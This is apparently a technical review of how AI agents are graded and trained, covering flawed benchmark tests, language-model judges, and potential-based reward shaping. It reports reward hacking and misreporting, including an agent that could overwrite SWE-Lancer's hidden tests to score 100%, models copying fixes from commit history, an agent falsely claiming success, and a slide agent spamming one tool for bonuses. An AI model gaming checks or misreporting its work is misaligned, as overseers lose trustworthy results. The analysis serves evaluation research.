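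The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, solving only the sound tasks would give a model at most about 70%, so at least about ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. A model may have passed others by remembering details that the tests require. On SWE-bench Verified, every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

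These audits count faulty tasks, but a faulty task does not misgrade every patch. The company Datacurve estimated the error rate for individual patches. It ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, then used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the benchmark's tests had accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24%. These figures need independent confirmation because Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, for which it reported rates of 0.3% and 1.1%, and its judge may have made mistakes.

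Weak tests can inflate a score much further. KernelBench tests GPU code on random numbers but never varies the size or memory layout of the input. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without knowing the password. An agent could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without completing any tasks.

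A patch that passes sound tests may still not be good enough for a project to accept. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for their strictness. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

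Some of these rejections concerned style or project conventions, which the tests were not meant to measure. Others were for patches that broke other code or did not fix the issue. The agents had only one attempt and could not respond to a review, whereas human developers normally can. The newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. The study is still much stronger than METR's earlier comparison, which covered 18 tasks and one model and relied on METR's own reviewers.

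In METR's study, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's count of overly strict tests was much higher because OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model often failed. Neither sample gives the error rate for the full benchmark.

### Reading the transcript with a language model

A developer who has no tests or target state can give the transcript to a language model to grade. *AdaRubric* (Liang Ding, 2026) proposes one way to do this. The model first writes a rubric for the task, by default with five weighted criteria and a description of each score from 1 to 5. It then scores every step on every criterion and estimates how relevant the step is to that criterion. A program combines the step scores into one score per criterion, and the criterion scores into a grade for the episode.

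The rule for combining scores can change whether an episode passes. Suppose the calendar agent's five steps score 5, 1, 5, 5 and 4 on one criterion and are equally relevant. Their average is 4, their geometric mean is 3.5 and their minimum is 1. Ding recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks, where one bad step should fail the episode. Averaging across criteria can also hide a failure. In one of Ding's examples, an agent scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its weighted average is 3.8, which clears a pass mark of 3.5. To catch such failures, AdaRubric can also set a minimum for each criterion.

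On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, AdaRubric's rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with those of human experts. GPT-4o reached 0.64 without a rubric, and 0.68 with a fixed rubric and as many calls as AdaRubric makes. The custom rubric therefore seems to account for most of the improvement. But the correlation only measures how well the grader ranks episodes, and a certificate depends more on how often a pass is correct.

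*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language-model judges, and the programmed rules that web benchmarks use, with expert labels. Six experts labelled 1,302 episodes by four agents on five benchmarks. Where a second expert labelled the same episode, the two agreed on success or failure 89.3% of the time. The study's main measure is precision, the share of passed episodes that really succeeded, while recall is the share of real successes that passed. The rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

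The rules often failed good attempts over trivial differences. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers correctly in a full sentence fails, because the rule accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park". The judges were more flexible, but about three in ten of the episodes they passed were failures. On WebArena, the success rates came out as follows:

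| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Programmed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

These errors can reverse the ranking of two agents. Both automatic graders scored Qwen2.5-VL higher than GPT-4o, while the experts scored it nine points lower.

Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's claims. In one office task, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the episode. In a separate test, a judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% when given a screenshot of the final page and 60.7% when given nothing from the page, so its verdicts apparently depended mostly on the agent's actions and stated reasoning. Today's models are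 much stronger than the ones in this study and may be less likely to accept false claims, but a developer would need to check a new judge against human labels before relying on it.

### Partial credit and formulas over step rewards

A pass-or-fail grade gives the calendar agent that forgot the email the same 0 as an agent that did nothing. Milestones allow partial credit. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) tracks them in τ-bench conversations, though it uses them for a simulated customer rather than to grade the agent. A language model turns the customer's request into a list of goals, such as cancelling one order and returning an item from another. During the conversation, it marks each goal as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error. A completed goal keeps its mark unless the conversation clearly shows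 that someone undid it. A grader could return the share of goals marked completed at the end. Without the exception for undone goals, an agent could cancel the order, restore it by mistake and still get the credit.

One rubric in the OpenEnv tutorial scores code by the share of tests it passes. A program that passes nine of ten tests gets 0.9, where SWE-bench would give it 0. The tutorial's `Gate` component can return zero for any program that passes fewer than half the tests. Partial credit makes small improvements visible but averages harder to interpret. A mean score of 0.6 could come from an agent that completes six tasks in ten or from one that makes progress on tasks but finishes none.

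The easiest whole-episode grade to build is a formula over the step rewards, such as their sum, limited to a range from 0 to 1. It would give half marks to the calendar attempt without the email, though the end-state grader fails that attempt. The formula needs no answer key, but it repeats every mistake in the step rewards, so it cannot independently check an agent trained on those rewards.

### What the end state leaves out

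An agent can leave the database in the right state by breaking the rules. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked how often this happened in τ-bench episodes by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. They gave a GPT-5 judge the policy, the answer key and the full transcript. The judge looked for actions that broke the policy, false statements about the policy, claims of actions the agent had not taken, and invented details such as prices or dates. It also checked whether the agent had respected the customer's preferences and answered every question. A success that failed any of these checks no longer counted.

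By this standard, between 27% and 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported contained a violation. The share of tasks that a model completed in all four attempts, called pass^4, fell from between 18% and 58% to between 2% and 24%, and the ranking of the models changed. These figures combine violations of very different seriousness, since an unanswered question disqualifies an episode just as an unauthorised refund does. They also depend on the judge, although Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand. τ-bench itself was partly at fault, because some task definitions omitted legitimate solutions and quirks in the simulated customer let other agents succeed by accident.

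Hidden tests have the same limitation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history. A copied patch passes the same tests as an original one. To tell them apart, a grader would have to check which files and commands the agent used.

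Lucky guesses can be just as hard to detect. When several credit cards are on file, an agent that picks one without asking gets full marks if its choice matches the answer key. Repeated attempts can reveal some of this luck, because a guess is unlikely to be right every time, but they are less useful when the agent always makes the same guess.

A grader that checks the end state can detect an unintended side effect only if it checks the data that changed. Comparing whole databases would reveal an extra order, but checking only for the requested order would not. Neither would reveal a confidential email if sent messages were stored outside the database. Language models that read the transcript did not reliably detect side effects in AgentRewardBench either. When the GPT-4o mini judge reported one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time, and some versions of the judge missed two thirds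 of the real ones.

The end state also shows little about how efficiently the agent worked. Cao and colleagues note that a refund that takes 20 turns counts the same as one that takes three. Sierra found that some models in its banking tasks took nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy. Developers can easily report time, turns and computing cost beside the success rate, without merging them into one grade.

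These omissions do not justify replacing end-state checks with a judgement of the path. A convincing explanation persuaded the judge in the case of the missing search filter, but it does not change a database. The programmed rules in AgentRewardBench were also more precise than any of the language models, though they rejected far more good attempts. An agent that can tamper with the evidence can still defeat an end-state check, as the overwritten tests in SWE-Lancer showed.

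A grader can use the end state to decide whether the task is complete, then reject the episode if the path contains a forbidden action. Cao and colleagues suggest using programs for rules with a definite answer and a language model for questions of meaning. In the calendar task, a program could search the tool log for any attempt to open a private diary. A rule requiring the agent to check the room before moving the meeting would be riskier, because it could fail an agent that already had the room's free times from an earlier search.

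## When does adding per-step rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

The calendar attempt without the email earned 0.5 in step rewards but failed the end-state grader. A developer can reduce this conflict by using the grader's score as a final reward and keeping the step rewards as extra guidance, which researchers call shaping. Shaping can change which policy earns the most reward, although some kinds provably cannot.

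Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a safe form. The developer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s', the added reward is

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the agent gains whatever the potential rises by and loses whatever it falls by. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the developer can assume more about the environment. Other forms can still be harmless in a particular task. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that such exceptions exist in every non-trivial environment, but recognising one requires knowledge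 of which actions are optimal.

### Why the added rewards cancel

The proof for a finite episode takes a few lines. In an episode of three steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)]

The term γΦ(s_1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s_2). Only γ³Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_0) is left. For an episode of N steps,

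shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The starting potential Φ(s_0) can't favour one policy over another, because the agent has not yet acted. But the agent influences where the episode ends, so the final state's potential can change which policy it prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One earns a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The potential of the state before them is the same for both, so we can leave it out and compare shaped rewards of 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent prefers the ending that earns 0 whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

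The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of steps. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the last shaping reward instead, but that leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the total, which causes the same problem.

This condition is easy to miss because it does not arise in a process that runs forever. In such a process, an agent that reaches its final state stays there and receives (γ − 1)Φ at every later step. The discounted sum of these rewards is −Φ, which cancels the leftover potential. If a program stops the episode instead, the agent never receives them, so the leftover potential is not cancelled.

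In the calendar task, a developer could set the potential to 0 at the start, 0.5 once the clash is gone, and 0.8 once the attendees also know the new time. With γ = 1, the successful attempt earns 0.5 for moving the review and 0.3 for the email. The final report ends the episode, so the potential drops from 0.8 to 0. That step also receives the outcome reward of 1, so it earns 0.2 and brings the total to 1. The attempt without the email earns 0.5 for moving the review and loses 0.5 when the episode ends, for a total of 0. Both totals now equal the grader's score.

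In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) prove a version of the theorem for agents with a step limit. They train a controller to choose a frozen language model's next step, such as retrieving, drafting, checking, revising or submitting. If the potential is zero at the limit, every policy's expected shaped return equals its expected task score minus the average starting potential. That average is the same for every policy, so shaping does not change how the policies rank. This also holds among only the policies that a particular model can follow, which matters because a small model may be unable to follow the optimal one. Yi and Song trained their controller with a potential of zero everywhere, so their experiments show how well it learned from final scores and do not test shaping.

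For a language-model agent, the natural input to a potential is the transcript so far. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) allows any bounded potential that depends on the history before an action, but requires the discount factor in the shaping reward to match the one in the return. If a developer uses 0.99 in the shaping formula but the trainer adds up the rewards without discounting, each intermediate state lowers the total reward by 1% of that state's potential. Fifty steps in states with a potential of 0.8 would lower it by 0.4, so the agent would learn to avoid staying in promising states.

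### The profit from looping

Many intuitive step rewards reward the agent for reaching a good state but don't penalise it for leaving. Suppose the calendar environment gives 0.5 whenever the last overlap disappears. The agent can move the review to 15:00 and collect 0.5, move it back to 10:00 without penalty, and repeat. Each loop takes two steps, so an agent with a limit of 40 steps can earn 10 from 20 loops. An honest attempt earns 1.8, made up of 0.5 for removing the clash, 0.3 for the email and 1 for the outcome. The agent could also loop for most of the episode and do the task properly at the end. An end-state grader would pass that attempt, although the attendees' calendars would have changed more than a dozen times.

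Discounting does not remove the incentive to loop. With γ = 0.95, looping forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 5.1.

If the potential is 0.5 for a calendar without the clash and 0 for one with it, moving the review away adds a reward of 0.5γ. Moving it back adds −0.5, which is discounted to −0.5γ because it comes one step later, so the two rewards sum to zero.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two older examples of the same mistake. An agent rewarded for balancing a bicycle may ride in circles if turning towards its destination is risky. A robot footballer rewarded for getting the ball may collect that reward repeatedly instead of scoring.

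Giving each bonus only once per episode stops the loop, but Wang, Tang and colleagues point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) that a one-time bonus can still change which approach the agent prefers. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and one approach succeeds 90% of the time with no bonus, while another succeeds 70% of the time and always earns a bonus of 0.3. Their expected returns are 0.9 and 1.0, so an agent that maximises expected return would choose the less reliable approach.

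### What GRPO does with a potential

The attempts in a GRPO group normally start from the same state. If the trainer adds up each attempt's rewards before comparing attempts, correct potential shaping has no effect. The four calendar attempts in the first example had outcome rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. With a starting potential of 0.25, a final potential of zero and γ = 1, their returns become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The mean falls by 0.25 and the standard deviation stays at 0.433, so the advantages are still 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four attempts had failed, every return would be −0.25 and every advantage would still be zero. Shaping therefore does not help this version of GRPO with tasks that the agent never completes.

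Developers can test this by adding a potential to such a setup. If the computed advantages change, the added rewards are not cancelling. This doesn't always indicate a mistake, since the attempts may have started from different states, which adds noise unrelated to the agent's actions.

A potential can help when the trainer gives credit step by step. Suppose it credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. With γ = 1 and an outcome reward R, the cancellation leaves

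credit for step t = R − Φ(s_t)

where s_t is the state just before the action. The potential now works as a baseline. The next table uses the illustrative chances of success from the AgentPRM example as the potential, for the successful attempt and for one that is identical until the agent reports completion without sending the email:

| Step | Potential before the step | Credit with the email | Credit without the email |
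|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List Tuesday's meetings | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2. Request 14:00, but the room is taken | 0.26 | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| 3. Move the review to 15:00 | 0.31 | 0.69 | −0.31 |
| 4. Email the attendees, or report too early | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 5. Report that the work is complete | 0.98 | 0.02 | – |

In the failed attempt, the premature report now gets the largest penalty, because success was most likely just before it. The correct early steps still get some penalty. The baseline does not depend on the agent's next action, so it doesn't bias the average update. An accurate potential reduces the noise, and a poor one can increase it.

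The trainer could also credit each step with only its own shaped reward. If the potential is accurate, this reward is the "progress" that AgentPRM measures. But an inaccurate potential can then mislead the agent, because a step that raises the potential is no longer penalised when the potential later falls.

### Changes that undo the guarantee

Developers often modify rewards to keep training stable, but several common changes, including clipping, stop the terms from cancelling. If the program keeps the rises in potential and replaces the falls with zero, the agent can again gain reward by looping. A symmetrical limit can have the same effect. Suppose every shaping reward has to lie between −0.3 and 0.3. An agent that raises the potential from 0 to 0.8 in four equal steps collects 0.8. If a single action then undoes all four steps, it loses only 0.3, so each round gains it 0.5. The same limit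 would also reduce the final penalty for the potential's return to zero.

A flat reward of b per step adds b × N to the return of an N-step episode. This leaves the best behaviour unchanged when all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it favours long episodes if b is positive and short ones if b is negative. Some developers want a small penalty per step to keep episodes short, but the penalty is then part of the objective. Yi and Song prove that a bonus for a particular kind of action, such as checking or revising, can also change the optimal policy. For example, if checking a draft lowers its expected score from 0.90 to 0.88, a checking bonus of 0.05 makes checking the better choice.

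A numerical check can fail to detect a potential that isn't zero at the end. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's progress score as the potential and prove that even very inaccurate scores leave the optimal policies unchanged. The proof assumes an endless process with γ below 1, so the leftover potential fades away. But they test the result on a three-state task that the best policy finishes in two steps, with γ = 0.9. When the potential is 1 everywhere, including at the end, the value of the best policy falls from 0.90 to 0.71, because the starting potential subtracts 1 and the final potential adds back only 0.81.

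The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials that Hounwanou and colleagues tried. But their task has only one ending, so Grześ's problem of choosing between endings cannot arise. A more extreme final potential would still have changed the best policy. With a final potential of −10, finishing would be worth 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2 and waiting forever would be worth −1, both before subtracting the starting potential.

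Rescaling rewards separately at each step causes a less obvious problem. *SocialRL* (2026) analyses a step-by-step version of GRPO that standardises step rewards across the whole group, then adds them up with discounting. It proves that, if every attempt has the same number of turns, the average update approaches the usual direction as the group grows, apart from a positive scale factor.

When attempts differ in length, the trainer subtracts the group's average per-step reward more times from the longer ones. If two failed attempts take 10 and 30 steps, with a starting potential of 0.2, a final potential of zero and γ = 1, each attempt's shaping rewards add up to −0.2, and the average over all 40 steps is −0.01. After the trainer subtracts this average from every reward, the short attempt totals −0.1 and the long one 0.1. Training would therefore reinforce the longer attempt, even though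 both failed.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make tiny rewards as influential as large ones. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, asked agents in the ALFWorld household simulation to predict features of their next observation. Each step's reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, compared with 10 for completing the task. But the trainer standardised step rewards across a pool of up to 200 steps from four attempts. When all four attempts failed, the reward of 10 never appeared, and the small prediction rewards supplied much of the remaining variation. Dividing by the standard deviation then turned them into positive and negative advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller did not help, because the standard deviation shrank with it.

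With a 4-billion-parameter model, adding the prediction reward cut success from 49.5% to 1.0%. When Wang subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, the agent reached 51.6% with the prediction reward and 52.6% without it. Most of these figures come from single runs, but the effect of removing the division is far too large to be noise. The theorem did not fully cover this reward, because the potential scored the agent's own predictions. An agent could raise the potential by predicting better or by staying where little changes, and its predictions affected both the starting and final potential.

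### The slide-making agent

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a language model to research and design business presentations with 14 tools. A scoring program rates the deck's quality Q from 0 to 1 as a weighted average of six measures, including layout, content and how well another model can guess the original instructions from the slides. The reward for a step is

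r = (Q_new − Q_old) + action bonus

The bonus is 0.01 for a successful action, 0.1 for successfully finalising the deck and −0.02 for a failed action. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam call this formula potential-based shaping, which they say is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Over an episode, the changes in quality add up to the final quality minus the initial quality. This breaks the rule that the final potential must be zero, but it is harmless because final quality is what the researchers want to maximise. The quality changes spread the main reward over the steps of the episode. If the environment also rewarded final quality at the end, final quality would count twice, but the ranking of policies would stay the same.

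The action bonus does not cancel in this way. Suppose an agent makes a deck with a quality of 0.8 in 20 successful turns, including the last one to finalise it. Its return is 0.8 + 19 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 1.09. A second agent makes the same deck but calls the tool `review_deck` 15 times before finalising, using all 35 allowed turns. Its return is 1.24. Even if its deck had a quality of only 0.7, its return would be 1.14, still higher than the first agent's. The bonus therefore changes the optimal policy, and the claim of invariance is wrong for the reward as a whole.

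After 1,000 training steps, the agent called `review_deck` on all 35 turns. It made no slides, scored 0 for quality and collected 0.35 in bonuses. A good deck with padding would have earned 1.24, so the agent had not found the best policy even under the flawed reward. It had settled on an action that always succeeds, while more useful tools sometimes fail.

The run does not show how much damage the bonus of 0.01 did on its own. The training program also used penalties of −1 for a failed tool call and −2 for output it could not read, which gave the agent a much stronger reason to choose safe actions. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also blame the absence of a penalty on drift from the original model, and the use of only two attempts per group. With two attempts, GRPO gives the better one an advantage of about 1 and the other about −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 0.5. They recommend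 penalising calls to tools that only report the deck's status, or reducing the reward each time the agent repeats such a call.

### Optimal policies and finite training runs

The theorem compares the returns of policies, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good one. Hounwanou and colleagues write that a poor potential will, at worst, slow learning. With a fixed training budget, slower learning can still produce a worse agent.

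Forbes and colleagues found such a gap in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. They tested three existing ways of adding exploration bonuses without changing the optimal policies. None did better than an ordinary exploration bonus, which carries no such guarantee. One method lets the agent collect bonuses throughout the episode and subtracts them all at the last step, which preserves the optimal policies in theory but is apparently hard to learn from.

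The theorem allows a potential of any size, but the size can also matter in practice. If the potential just before the goal is 1.5 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the final step has a total reward of −0.5. The agent has already received the 1.5, so the total for the episode is still correct, but an agent that has not yet learned this may avoid finishing. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) therefore keeps the potential below 0.9 when the goal reward is 1. It learns the potential from a small model's comparisons of pairs of images and sets it to zero at the end of each episode. Errors in the comparisons can slow the robot's learning without changing which behaviour is best.

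Shaping rewards that carry no guarantee can still be very useful, but they can also do harm. Wang, Tang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward functions for small neural networks learning to navigate grid worlds. Its first attempts sometimes reduced average success, from 64.4% without shaping to 38.2% in LavaGap, where the agent has to avoid lava, and from 99.8% to 85.3% in a small puzzle with a locked door. Most of the faulty functions either gave shaping rewards that accumulated without the agent completing the task, or read the environment's data incorrectly.

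The researchers then ran short training trials and let the model revise its code up to three times. One of their warning signs was an average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%. In a larger version of the locked-door puzzle, the revised rewards raised success from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. In LavaGap, success with the revised rewards was only 54.4%, lower than without shaping, though scores there varied by around 20 points between runs. Much of the benefit seems to have come from telling the model about common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues put the same warnings in the prompt for the first attempt, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain from revising the code.

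## Do per-step rewards produce agents that score better on whole episodes?

Advocates claim three practical benefits for step rewards. They could help an agent reach the same score with less training, reach a higher final score, or learn tasks where outcome-only training makes no progress because every attempt fails. A result can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an influential early paper on mathematical problem solving, compared models trained to score solutions using labels for each step with models trained using labels for whole solutions. Each model then chose one of 500 solutions to each problem. The models trained on step labels chose better at every amount of training data. This is good evidence that step labels produce better scoring models, but the comparison did not include training an agent on their scores.

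### How much data each kind of score needs

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with a total reward but no step rewards. Their method estimates step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then passes them to an ordinary algorithm that expects step rewards. If one calendar attempt scores 1 and an otherwise identical attempt without the email scores 0.7, the method can estimate the email's reward as 0.3.

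They prove that, with high probability, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most of the order

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

where H is the number of steps, N the number of recorded attempts, M the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the allowed chance of failure. C measures how well the data covers the policy. For each action in each state, it compares how often the policy takes that action with how often it appears in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios.

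For a fixed error, the number of attempts in this bound grows with H³. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcomes alone are no harder to learn from than step rewards, apart from factors that are polynomial in the episode's length. These factors can still be large in practice, but they are far smaller than the exponential factor many researchers expected. That expectation came from requiring the data to cover whole trajectories. Suppose an episode has ten steps, with one state and two actions at each, and the data comes from choosing actions uniformly at random. A policy that always picks the first action has a ratio of 2 at every step, but its whole trajectory has a ratio of 2^10, or 1,024.

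The coverage assumption is hard to meet for language-model agents. If the state is the full transcript, the last state contains everything that happened before it, so the ratio for the last step equals the ratio for the whole trajectory, and C can be enormous. Learning from step rewards also relies on coverage, so the comparison can still hold, but the guarantee may require an unrealistic amount of data in both cases. The theorem also assumes that the step rewards are true parts of the final score, but a judge's labels may be wrong.

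The same paper proves that the advantage function of any policy, which AgentPRM calls "progress", is a valid step reward, while rewarding steps by the Q-function, or "promise", can lead to a worse policy. This fits the theory of reward shaping.

When the agent has to collect its own data, learning from outcomes alone can take far more episodes than learning from step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns from outcomes with about H times as many episodes as a known method needs with step rewards. This result assumes that some single dataset could cover every policy the agent might try. Without that assumption, they construct two-step tasks where the gap grows exponentially with d, the number of unknown values that the rewards depend on. With step rewards, an agent can get within ε of the best return in about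 d²/ε² episodes. With outcomes alone, it needs at least e^(cd) episodes, for some constant c, even to get within 0.1.

Learning from outcomes can therefore be hard even when episodes are short. It is hard in the two-step tasks because the agent must search a huge set of actions for the few that reveal anything useful. A language-model agent also has a huge set of possible actions, but its earlier training makes most of them very unlikely. The theory doesn't establish whether a given agent faces the same search problem.

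*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a different estimate for training a verifier, a model that checks chains of reasoning. If no step in the chain is redundant, step labels reduce the number of training examples needed by a factor of about n / ln n, where n is the number of steps. That factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The estimate applies to learning to recognise errors, which is easier to analyse than learning to act.

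### The step credit inside GRPO

Outcome-only GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, but the update sums the contributions of all the attempts in a group. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this produces a form of per-step credit whenever several attempts begin with the same text.

The four calendar attempts have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Suppose the successful attempt and the one without the email have the same first three steps, word for word. Each shared step gets an advantage of 1.73 from the success and −0.58 from the failure, which average 0.58. A reward of 0.5 for the step, the mean outcome of the two attempts that contain it, would give the same result, because (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 0.58. Once the attempts diverge, the email gets 1.73 and the premature report gets −0.58. GRPO therefore reinforces the three good steps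 overall, even though one of the attempts that contain them failed.

The proof assumes that the trainer makes one update per batch and gives every token in the group equal weight. The result also depends on how much text the attempts share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that only 12 of 6,700 groups of six attempts had no shared opening. All 1,100 groups of 36 attempts had some overlap. These counts include very short overlaps, but the shared portion grew as the model's accuracy levelled off.

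Sullivan and Koller argue that, because of this built-in credit, GRPO may not need to be adapted to step rewards. The argument is weaker for agents, because their attempts can diverge after a single different word of reasoning. GRPO then treats the attempts as unrelated, even if they later reach the same state. GiGPO can still compare them at that state, and it outperformed GRPO in two independent reproductions, which suggests that the built-in credit misses something useful. The built-in credit also disappears when every attempt fails.

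They also identify a weakness in how GRPO uses this credit. Suppose three of six attempts share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three each score 0.5. The opening has a mean of 0.33, below the group's mean of 0.42, so the update makes it less likely, even though it led to the best attempt. The effect is also three times as large because three attempts contain the opening. Their remedy divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. This raised average accuracy in three of four pairs of training runs on mathematics and slightly lowered it in the fourth.

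### Final scores

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied how often an agent received a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 episodes of TextWorld, a text adventure game with built-in step rewards, and tested it on 100 new games. They used RLOO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a critic. Before training, the model won 29% of games.

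| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (completion only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

With both methods, the most frequent rewards gave better results than rewarding completion alone. But PPO gained nothing from the intermediate frequency, which is hard to explain if more frequent rewards are simply better. Wang and Ammanabrolu report one result per setting, with no repeated training runs. Each score comes from 100 games, so its standard error is about 5 points, not counting differences between runs. The study is evidence that the most frequent rewards raise the final score in this game, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

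Two larger comparisons tested partial credit at the end of an episode, not rewards for individual steps. In Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, the task is TravelPlanner, where an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. The itinerary succeeds only if it satisfies every commonsense rule and every requirement from the user. The researchers first trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,198 successful demonstrations, then used GRPO with four different rewards. These are the success rates on 1,000 test tasks:

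| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (demonstrations only) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Credit for each fully satisfied group of rules | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| The above plus credit for the share of rules satisfied | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Staged, from detailed credit to success only | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

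Wu and colleagues' conclusion that outcome-only feedback is insufficient is stronger than their scores justify. They base it on the success-only reward never coming first, but that reward was within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best result for the three models. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of test tasks alone, and they report no repeated runs. Training with any of the rewards more than tripled the success rate at the 3B size, and the choice between rewards mattered much less.

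Training with detailed credit can also raise a model's score on the training task while lowering its scores on other tasks. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the 7B model's average accuracy fell from 41.9% after the demonstrations to 36.7% after training with the most detailed reward. It was 38.7% with the success-only reward and 42.9% with credit for each fully satisfied group of rules.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue the opposite of Wu and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, with groups of 32 attempts. The model succeeded on 79.5% of 168 new tasks when trained with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and on 77.7% when the reward was the share of tests passed. Each figure is the mean of four evaluations of one trained model. They estimate an error of about half a percentage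 point from the evaluations but could not measure variation between training runs, so they call the difference suggestive.

This is reasonable evidence that partial credit was unnecessary in their setting, but much weaker evidence against step rewards, which they did not test in the same setup. The closest comparison for step rewards on AppWorld is a single pair of runs in which Gandhi and colleagues gained 3.2 points by dividing credit by step.

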